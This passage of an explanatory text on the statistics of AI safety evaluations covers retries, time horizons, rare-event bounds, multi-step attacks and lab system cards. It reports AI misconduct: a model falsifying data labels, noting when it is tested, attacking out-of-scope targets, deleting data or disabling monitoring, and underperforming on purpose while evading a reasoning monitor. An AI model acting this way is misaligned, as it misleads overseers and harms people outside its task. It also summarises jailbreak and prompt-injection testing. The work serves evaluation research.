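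Both statistics are accurate, but the number of scenarios solved rose by half while the average success rate more than doubled. Unsolved scenarios contribute nothing to the average, so dividing the average by the share of scenarios solved gives each model's success rate on the scenarios it could solve, which was about 66% for Astra and 45% for Sol. Astra solved more scenarios and solved them more reliably, but the count of nine out of ten shows only the first improvement.

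A count of tasks solved at least once also grows with the number of runs. A model with a 10% success rate on every scenario would solve about nine of the ten at least once if it had 22 runs at each. Irregular does not give the number of runs per scenario, but the average it reports is too high for a model that weak.

Irregular's shorter Atomic Challenges show a similar gap. Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. It succeeded in every run on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but in only 52% of runs on evasion (avoiding detection), so both unsolved challenges must be in evasion. The high total obscures how little Astra improved on Sol's 51% in this one weak area. Evasion may matter most for an attacker who has only one chance before the defenders react.

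ExploitBench scores repeated attempts even more leniently. It combines five attempts at each of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. If any attempt gains full control of the program, the model gets full credit for that vulnerability. Otherwise, the score counts every distinct intermediate achievement across the five attempts, so a model could earn credit for 12 of the 16 achievements without reaching 12 in any single attempt.

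OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 100% among the model's main achievements. The score means that Astra fully exploited each vulnerability in at least one of five attempts, not that it succeeded in every attempt. A model with a 56% chance of exploiting each vulnerability in each attempt would have an even chance of the same score.

OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. On this version, noze lists Astra at 39.0% and Sol at 11.5%. OpenAI suspects that memorised vulnerabilities inflated the older score of 100%, but they may not explain the whole drop. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder, and the two scores may be different statistics, since OpenAI discusses the newer test in terms of how often the model gained full control.

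In tests of safeguards, the attacker gets the retries and the model has to resist every time. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the model gets credit only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacks within the attacker's budget. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, to test prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the model. Across 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts averaged 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

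The 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts isn't enough to predict the rate over 100. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, it would imply a rate of about 0.6% per attempt and 45% over 100. If instead attempts always succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the rate would stay at 8.5%. OpenAI also plots the results for one and ten attempts, which helps to distinguish these cases.

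### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports a model's ability as a length of time. It estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

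A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *tdko's shortform* gives METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. An employer who wants dependable work would look at the 80% figure or something stricter, while an attacker who can easily retry would want to know about tasks on which the model succeeds less than half the time.

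METR's curve can give a rough answer. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two GPT-5 figures imply a b of about 0.8. The curve then crosses 20% at about 12.5 hours, more than five times the 50% horizon. It crosses 99% at about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

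These calculations depend on the curve having the right shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The half-minute estimate for GPT-5 is especially uncertain because it extends the curve across the flat region.

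An individual model's results can be more irregular than any smooth curve. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that the model, which has a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours but on about half of those that take four to sixteen.

A 50% horizon also doesn't indicate whether retrying would help. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on each run of every task, it would have solved 98% of the tasks at least once in six runs. It solved about two thirds. But six failures do not prove that a model can't do a task, because a model with a 39% success rate would still fail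 all six runs 5% of the time.

Longer horizons have become harder to measure. METR has warned that the task suite it was using in spring 2026 gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times; the rest were estimated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because the model had nearly exhausted the suite. A verdict of "below 24 hours" would have matched the central estimate, even though much of the interval lies above 24 hours.

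Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans adds to the problem. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold.

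METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers METR's November 2026 update, reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

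### What it means to see no successes

Evaluators often run a dangerous task ten times, see no successes and record a fail. With 95% confidence, that result only shows that the true success rate is below about 26%. If the rate were any higher, ten runs would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. For n runs without a success, the upper bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of n failures in a row. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, so 300 runs without a success give a bound of about 1%.

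This applies to tasks as well as runs. FrontierCyber, another of Irregular's suites, tests models on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges, but none of the seven in the hardest category, Elite. If those seven were a random sample of Elite-level challenges and Astra had tried each once, it might still be able to solve up to 35% of challenges at that level. Repeated runs at the same seven would show more clearly whether Astra could solve them, but would provide less information about other challenges.

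Even 100 runs can be far too few to detect rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, placed Astra in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. The table shows how likely smaller tests would have been to miss this behaviour.

| Runs | 95% upper bound if none show the behaviour | Chance of seeing none at a true rate of 0.17% |
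|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 84% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | almost zero |

Apollo had given Sol only 100 runs, which was enough to detect such a common behaviour, since 36 of them contained falsified labels. But the same test would probably have found none in Astra, and a reader comparing 36 with zero might have concluded that the problem was gone. The larger test showed that Astra still falsified labels, but about 200 times less often than Sol.

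Apollo also did 20,000 control runs with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. Astra falsified no data in these runs, which puts the upper bound on its falsification rate there at 0.015%. The 95% interval for the original rate is about 0.10% to 0.27%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The 10,000 runs give a precise rate for the simulation, but the rate in real use could be quite different if the model acts differently when it believes nobody is testing it. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

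### From a rate to a number of events

Multiplying a rate by a stated volume of use makes it easier to interpret. To estimate how often Astra would misbehave as a coding assistant, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had the model generate a new final turn for each conversation, leaving the earlier turns unchanged. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling monitoring. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or higher (0.063%), while Sol received 73.

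Over a million similar tasks, Astra's rate would produce about 630 flags, though sampling error alone makes anything from about 430 to 880 plausible. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which would indicate misbehaviour as part of a broader plan. But finding none in 54,218 tasks is still consistent with a rate of up to 55 per million, so dozens of cases could occur in a month of heavy use.

OpenAI tested one final turn per task, but a working session may contain many turns, which makes a flag more likely in a session than in a single turn. If each of 20 turns had the same independent chance of a flag, about 1.2% of sessions would contain at least one. The monitor will also flag some turns by mistake and may miss some real cases.

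The rate should also come from situations like the ones it is applied to. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Over a million uses, that would mean about 120,000 attacks at the first rate and 4,000 at the second. The right figure depends mostly on how real users write their instructions. OpenAI similarly warns that its coding results come from internal traffic and may not carry over to customers.

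If a thousand people make the same request and the model's weakness is the same each time, they may all succeed or all fail. The expected number of successes is the same as for independent attempts, but the chance of at least one success can be much lower.

A single success can be much more serious if it can be copied. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of getting a working exploit from a model. On average, ten will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. If the first person to succeed publishes the exploit, the other 9,999 can use it without getting one from the model themselves. OpenAI accounts for this in its safeguards by prioritizing jailbreaks that many people could reuse. A pass-fail threshold on the success rate of a single attempt captures little of this risk.

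### Noise at the pass mark

When a model's true success rate is close to the pass mark, a test with few runs can easily give the wrong result. If the mark is 50%, a model with a true success rate of 45% will pass almost half of all ten-run tests. It will pass about 18% of tests with 100 runs and roughly 0.1% of tests with 1,000 runs.

This noise also affects the count. With four such tasks and ten runs at each, the correct count is zero, but the measured count will be three or four about 31% of the time. Two tests of an unchanged model will give the same count only about 27% of the time. A developer could therefore mistake a rise from one to three between versions for progress.

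An interval around each success rate makes the noise visible, though the most familiar formula is unsuitable for small tests. It takes the observed rate and adds or subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With no successes in ten runs, p is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result, using the spread expected at each of those rates. For the same ten failures, it runs from 0% to 28%. An exact calculation that leaves 2.5% on each side gives an upper limit of 31%. (The earlier figure of 26% puts the whole 5% on one side.)

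OpenAI uses Wilson intervals in some of its tests, including one of whether Astra could deliberately underperform on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge. It sampled three answers to each question. Repeated answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so 1,200 answers usually contain less information than 1,200 separate questions would. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.5, they would be worth only 600 independent answers:

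1,200 / (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5) = 600

An interval that ignored this would be too narrow, and the correct one would be about 40% wider.

More runs cannot make up for having few tasks if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond them. Astra's average of 59% on CyScenarioBench comes from ten scenarios, one of which it never solved. Even if Irregular had measured every success rate perfectly, and all nine solved scenarios had the same rate, the 95% margin for similar scenarios would be about 15 percentage points either way. Any variation among the nine would widen the margin. If the question is only whether Astra can solve these ten, that margin does not apply, and the uncertainty depends on the number of runs.

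### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Directly ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, proposes extrapolating instead, starting from the fact that some queries are riskier than others. Almost all queries may have a negligible chance of producing a dangerous answer, while a few have a much higher chance. As more people use the model, it becomes more likely that somebody sends one of the risky queries.

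The method therefore estimates an elicitation probability for each query in a test set, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour being tested. If that behaviour is a specific piece of text, an evaluator with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate this chance without waiting for the text to appear, even when it is far below one in a thousand. The method then fits the largest probabilities in the set with an extreme-value distribution, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The forecast extends the pattern in the test data, plotted on logarithmic scales, to the number of queries expected in real use.

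In an invented example, the riskiest query in a typical sample of 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the dangerous answer. In samples of 1,000, the riskiest query has a chance of one in 100,000, and in samples of 10,000, one in 10,000. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of a million queries would produce the dangerous answer 1% of the time. An evaluator who ran the original 100 queries once each would almost certainly see no dangerous answer and record a pass.

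This uses much more of the available information than a count of failures does, but it rests on two assumptions. One is that the test queries resemble the ones users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests drawing them from past use or a small trial release, in the hope that, for many risks, past queries represent future ones. That is reasonable for accidental harm but less convincing for deliberate misuse, because attackers change their methods when a model refuses them and share the methods that work.

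The other assumption is that the pattern continues beyond the data. A test set may contain no example of the kind of query that causes most of the trouble at scale, in which case the fitted curve will describe the wrong tail. The paper proposes checking the fit for each forecast and adding uncertainty estimates as future improvements. Until then, evaluators should not treat a forecast of one event per million queries as a measured rate. Comparing it with a pass mark would give a verdict with no indication of how easily it could be wrong.

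Evaluators can also search for rare behaviour by optimising queries until one produces it. This is closer to what a determined attacker does, and it can find failures that ordinary queries would almost never reveal. But finding a failure this way doesn't show how often users would come across it. The paper recommends weighing the two approaches together, since they rely on different assumptions. It also suggests repeating the forecast during deployment, when new queries can show whether the extrapolation is holding and whether users' behaviour has changed.

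## What if a harm needs every step, or only one of several routes?

The formula for expected harm adds up tasks as if each stood for a separate harm. That works for a suite covering ten unrelated kinds of fraud. But a serious attack usually requires several steps to succeed in sequence, and there is often more than one way to carry it out. The right way to combine the results depends on which tasks are steps in the same route and which belong to alternative routes, and a count of pass-fail verdicts doesn't include that information.

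### Chains of steps and alternative routes

Suppose an attack takes five steps and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time. If the pass mark is 50%, the model passes the test for every step. But if the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack only 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵). To have a 50% chance of completing the attack, it would need to succeed at each step 87% of the time, or 93% if the attack took ten steps.

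When an attack requires every step, one weak step can make the whole attack unlikely to succeed. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on four steps and 1% of the time on the fifth. It passes four tasks out of five but completes the attack only about 1% of the time. A model that succeeds 49% of the time on all five steps is more likely to complete the attack, at 2.8%, even though it passes none of the tasks.

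When any one of several routes is enough to cause the harm, the count of passed tasks understates the risk. If there are ten independent ways to break into a network and the model has a 10% chance of succeeding with each, it is scored as failing all ten tasks. But the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Many harms combine the two patterns. A route is one complete way of causing a harm, made up of steps that must all succeed, and different routes can share a step. Suppose a gang has three ways into a hospital's network, and the model succeeds at each 40% of the time. However the gang gets in, it then has to avoid detection, which the model manages 60% of the time. The model passes one task out of four. If the tasks are independent, the chance that the attack succeeds is

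(1 − 0.6³) × 0.6 = 47%

If the same four tasks were consecutive steps that all had to succeed, the chance would be 3.8%. If any one of them were enough to cause the harm, it would be 91%. The success rates on the individual tasks are the same in all three cases, so an evaluator has to know how the attack works to choose between these figures.

Knowing the structure also helps a developer decide what to block. Halving the success rate for avoiding detection would cut the chance of a successful attack from 47% to 24%, because every route needs that step. Halving the success rate of one of the three ways in would cut it only to 43%.

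Any rule based on counting passes assumes something about how the harm depends on the skills tested. Requiring a pass on every task makes sense if the harm needs every skill, and requiring one pass makes sense if any one skill is enough. A three-out-of-four rule would fit a harm that needs any three of four skills, which is unusual.

### When successes come together

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. The table shows how the results for the ten break-in methods change when they aren't. In the middle row, one hospital in five has badly outdated security. Each method works half the time at those hospitals and never at the others. In the last row, all ten methods work at one hospital in ten and none work elsewhere.

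| How the ten methods are related | Expected successes | At least one | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 65% | 1.3% |
| Work only where security is outdated | 1 | 20% | 17% |
| All succeed or all fail | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Each method still works 10% of the time on average, so the expected number of successes is always one. Dependence makes the hospital safer if a single intrusion does all the damage, but much less safe if it takes four intrusions to overwhelm it.

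In a chain, the attacker benefits when steps tend to succeed together. If the five steps with 60% success rates always succeeded or failed together, the attack would succeed 60% of the time instead of 7.8%. Without knowing how the steps depend on each other, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 60%. For the ten methods of breaking in, the range is 10% to 100%.

One model's results on different tasks are likely to be correlated, because the same trained network attempts them all. If it learned little about a certain kind of memory error, it will tend to do badly on every exploit that involves one. The tasks may also share a scaffold with a missing tool, or a subject the model tends to refuse to discuss.

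Faulty tests can produce correlated failures too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model succeeded in 61.7% of runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and data tasks. With three runs at each task, it solved 66.7% of the tasks at least once and 58.3% every time. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, those figures would have been 94% and 23%. Anthropic notes that roughly a quarter of the tasks were impossible to satisfy as published. On a later version, which the benchmark's authors had reviewed and corrected, Mythos 5 succeeded in 79.3% of runs. Much of the consistent failure therefore probably came from errors in the benchmark.

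Dependence between steps can also make a chain less likely to succeed than the separate results suggest. A model may get into a network so clumsily that the defenders are looking for it when it tries to spread. Separate tests would miss this if each one started from a clean setup. The chain's chance of success depends on how likely the model is to complete each later step given how it completed the earlier ones.

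An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing the whole attack from start to finish, as Irregular does with its long attack scenarios. But complete successes may be rare. If the true success rate is 7.8%, ten runs would all fail about 45% of the time. Testing the individual steps as well would show how close the model came and where it got stuck.

### Retries and human help

Simple multiplication also assumes that one failure ends the attack. If the attacker can tell when a step has failed and try it up to three times, a 60% success rate per step becomes 94%, and the chance of completing all five steps rises from 7.8% to 72%. If the attacker instead has to restart the whole attack after each failure, three attempts give only a 22% chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent.

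A person can also repair steps where the model fails. If they can repair any one step, the model needs to succeed at only four of the five, which it does 34% of the time. If they can repair any two, it needs to succeed at only three, which it does 68% of the time.

Human help can change which of two models is more dangerous. Suppose a second model always succeeds at four of the steps and never at the fifth. It never completes the attack by itself, so it looks safer than the model that succeeds 60% of the time on every step. But an expert who can do the fifth step would complete the attack every time with its help.

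Because the missing steps differ between attackers, CSIS recommends that evaluations measure the remaining human interventions and physical constraints as well as the model's performance. The need for every step could also explain why the two biology studies described earlier disagreed. The model may have improved one step, writing the protocol, while the laboratory work still held people back. The studies also differed in other ways.

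People can fix a failed step only if they notice that it failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to misuse the model for biological and chemical weapons. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. The model also failed to recognize how errors compound over a long project. An expert should therefore be more likely than a novice to correct the same mistake by the model.

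### A rule that requires all ten pathogens

One evaluation in the Mythos 5.1 system card tests whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks DNA synthesis companies run on orders. Its thresholds are unusually strict. An automatic grader applies five criteria to the designs for each of ten pathogens. Anthropic declares even "low concern" only if the model meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens using at least one method, and "high concern" only if it does so using every method.

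Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen, so it did not reach the low-concern mark. Nor would a model that managed nine.

The rule measures whether the model is reliable across a wide range of pathogens. If a model's chance of success were the same for each pathogen and independent of the others, that chance would have to be 93% for the model to have an even chance of meeting the low-concern mark. At 50%, the model would meet the mark about once in a thousand tests, but would succeed with at least one pathogen in 99.9% of them.

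Someone planning an attack needs only one pathogen. The useful numbers for assessing this risk are how often the model succeeds with the easiest suitable pathogen and how dangerous that pathogen is. An increase from zero pathogens the model can help with to one may raise the risk more than an increase from one to nine, but neither would change the pass-fail verdict.

The grader's mistakes are a reasonable argument for a strict rule, though. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of designs that would not work. Assuming one design per pathogen and independent errors, a completely incapable model would seem to succeed with at least one pathogen in 65% of tests, but almost never with all ten. But if the grader wrongly rejects 10% of good designs, a perfect model would meet the strict rule only 35% of the time.

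Anthropic reports that the grading of some criteria can reject valid approaches and can also pass designs that would not produce a working virus. It says it is increasingly concerned that the scores are "not meaningful proxies" for whether the designs are biologically viable, and it plans to drop the evaluation. All the models it compared got the highest possible score on two criteria. They differed on the three that concern biological function, but Anthropic isn't confident that these differences reflect real-world success.

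Mythos 5.1's one success is therefore weak evidence of danger, especially since the model achieved it only once, and its failure with the other nine is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic concluded that the models can get past some of the screening criteria, but not reliably. Anthropic did not weaken its safeguards after the model missed the mark, because it already treats the model as able to give significant help with known biological weapons, and the model exceeded the marks on the other tests for that level.

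SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents a related test differently. It states that a version of OpenAI's model without safeguards found an approach that got past a commercial screening system in the large majority of attempts. This is closer to what an attacker would want to know, since one approach may be enough. The report also notes that the approach would be inconvenient to carry out, which a success rate alone would not show. The version with safeguards refused the task. The two results don't show which company's model is more capable, because the tests and scoring differ.

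Anthropic's rule has the advantage of being explicit. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the newer model falls short of the next biological capability level, which covers novel weapons, but complains that it is unclear what score would have been high enough. A developer could state a clear rule and give readers more useful information by also publishing the success rate for each pathogen and an estimate of the grader's error rates.

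### Strict grading and partial credit

Evaluators face the same choice within a single task when they decide whether to give partial credit.

The Legal Agent Benchmark, created by the legal software company Harvey, shows how much this can matter. The model receives a set of documents and must produce the kind of work a law firm partner might request from a junior lawyer. A second model grades the work against 23 to 194 criteria (median 56). On 1,235 of these tasks, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but fully passed only 16.9% of the tasks.

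If the model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion, it would fully pass a task with 56 criteria only 0.9% of the time. Even with 23 criteria, the smallest number in the benchmark, it would pass only 14.7% of the time. The actual pass rate was higher than that, so the missed criteria must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. Some tasks may have been harder than others. One mistake may also have caused several others, for example if the model misread a contract and based the rest of its work on that reading. The two averages fit either explanation, but in both cases multiplying the average rate would badly underestimate how often the model gets everything right.

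The 16.9% is the relevant figure for a law firm that wants to send out the document unread. A firm with a lawyer available to correct it may care more about the 92%, which leaves four or five missed criteria in a typical task. Neither figure measures how serious the mistakes are, since a missing heading and a wrong deadline could each count as one criterion.

A model can also improve on one kind of score while getting worse on the other. Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with additional safeguards, fully passed 19.1% of the tasks and met 90.8% of the criteria. It did better than Mythos 5 on the strict score and worse on the partial one. This could mean that it got more tasks completely right but made more mistakes on the rest. The comparison isn't exact, though, because Anthropic has updated its grading system since it first used the benchmark, and it tested Fable 5.1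 with safeguards active.

On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with credit for partial progress and 41.7% without it. Anthropic doesn't report both kinds of score for every test. For GDP.pdf, which tests work with professional documents, it reports only the average share of criteria met, 85.4%. For AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, it reports only the share of tasks completed in full, 31.4%. Part of the difference between the GDP.pdf and AutomationBench scores may come from how the tests are scored.

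As with the near misses on the mail server, which score is more useful for a dangerous task depends on whether the attacker can finish it. Reporting both scores and naming the failed steps would let readers judge the risk from attackers with different skills.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Strict grading also affects how progress looks over time. Researchers had used the word "emergent" for abilities that seemed to be missing from smaller language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring.

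Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation uses the same arithmetic as a chain of steps. If a model has an independent chance p of getting each digit right, its chance of getting all L digits right is pᴸ. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 60% to 90% raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 7.8% to 59%. A steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden new ability if the evaluator accepts only perfect answers. They acknowledge that the digits are not independent, but found that the formula roughly matched the results.

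"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using multiplication and addition problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. The jumps became smooth improvements when answers were scored by how far they were from the correct one. Adding more test questions also showed that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, performed above chance. In a collection of other published results, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

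*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) extends the argument to any benchmark that records only how often a score exceeds a threshold. The book therefore recommends checking a continuous score, where possible, before claiming that an ability has emerged.

Later work found that better scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice exams at different points in training. Performance stayed flat until the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then improved. The same turning point appeared whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, or a continuous measure of error called the Brier score.

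Other evidence points to gradual change. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of public results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models. They found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The researchers trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point, and tested them on adding longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing. Larger models were more likely to land in the successful cluster. Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size, but the most common result jumped once the successful cluster became the larger one. The two clusters remained when the researchers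 measured error on a continuous scale.

They found a similar pattern in a language model with about half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They reset its final layers 80 times, each time retraining it on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required multiple-choice format, while others performed at or above the level of guessing. A model three times as large consistently performed at or above that level. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sudden, random gains in small models during training, which happened when a model learned which parts of the text to attend to for a task.

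These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain. If the effect carries over, a developer that trains one model at a given size will usually see the most common outcome and can miss a substantial chance of a different one. The next model could also start passing several dangerous tasks at once if it happens to learn a skill they all depend on. Tracking partial progress would give early warning of jumps caused by strict grading, but it might give little warning of jumps caused by a newly learned skill.

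## What do the laboratories' reports let a reader calculate?

To check a published verdict, a reader needs the score, the pass mark, the reason for choosing that mark, and the number of tasks and runs behind the score. Estimating expected harm also requires figures for attempts and severity. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 let a reader check many of the verdicts, but they don't give enough information to calculate expected harm.

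### Three passes out of four, or two

OpenAI used four tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had High capability in biology, the level that concerns help to novices. All four cover practical laboratory knowledge. One consists of virology questions, some with images. In ProtocolQA Open-Ended, the model must find serious errors planted in published protocols. TroubleshootingBench sets the same task with 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not online. The fourth is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people usually learn only by doing the work or from someone who has.

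| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counts three passes using the last column. On raw scores, Astra passes only two, because it no longer passes the tacit knowledge test. It answered 38 of that test's 60 questions correctly and refused, or deliberately answered incompletely, another 16.

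To reach the 80% mark, Astra needed to get ten of the 16 questions it refused right. It got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, or 86%, which is a pass under SecureBio's method of leaving refusals out. It would probably also have passed if it had answered every question and the refused ones were no harder than the rest. They may have been harder, since the most specialised questions could also look the most dangerous. On the other three tests, the verdict is the same under each method.

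Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit, but it is a poor way to track progress because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI says some of its adjusted scores jumped, mostly because safety training made Astra refuse more often. A version of the model trained not to refuse would avoid much of the problem, and OpenAI used one for its tests of Critical capability.

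A reader can roughly estimate the noise from the number of questions. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for the adjusted tacit knowledge score runs from about 80% to 95%, with the lower end right at the mark. For the adjusted ProtocolQA score, it runs from 36% to 55%, which just includes the mark of 54%. A different set of equally hard questions could plausibly have reversed either verdict, but would have been much less likely to reverse the other two passes.

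The count can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning that strong models all score too near the top to be told apart. It is considering retiring both, which would change "three of four" to "one of two". Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, listed TroubleshootingBench but replaced the tacit knowledge test with one called "Biorisk knowledge".

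A reader can calculate expected successes from these scores, where a success is a correct answer, not a completed attack. Suppose a novice's project runs into five problems like those in TroubleshootingBench and Astra has to solve all of them. If the problems are independent, the raw score implies a 2.7% chance of success and the adjusted score implies 10%. Both scores are passes, but the adjusted score implies nearly four times the chance of success.

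All of this assumes that Astra was trying to do well. OpenAI told the model to underperform on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. Astra missed the ProtocolQA mark by nine points, so a drop as large as the one in the experiment would be enough to turn a pass into a fail. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when told to, not that it did so in the biology tests. But OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose.

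### Where the marks came from

Three of the marks for High capability are estimates of the score that an expert at the 80th percentile would get. For the virology test, SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, whose average score was 22.1%. Their 78th-percentile score was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31%. OpenAI used 19 scientists with doctorates for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench.

Twelve people's scores are too few to estimate an 80th percentile precisely. Even the range from the sixth-best score to the best would contain the true 80th percentile only about 91% of the time. The 36.4% mark is therefore less exact than it looks, although Astra cleared it by enough that this probably didn't affect the verdict.

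For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question and found that 80% of these answers were right. A model passes if it does at least as well. This is probably a stricter standard than on the other tests, where a pass means beating about four in five individual experts, because a group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's. A pass on any of these tests still adds the same amount to the count.

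Anthropic uses the same virology test but sets its pass mark at the experts' average, 22.1%. A model that scored 25% would pass at Anthropic and fail at OpenAI. The difference has no effect on current models, since Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, but a reader still can't compare two companies' counts without knowing their pass marks.

### None of four, at very different distances

The tests for Critical capability assess whether a model can help experts create new threats. OpenAI assumes that designing new pathogens is one of the main bottlenecks and uses four prediction tasks as stand-ins for that work. The table gives the best score OpenAI reports for either Astra or the version trained not to refuse.

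| What the model predicts | Measure | Mark | Best score |
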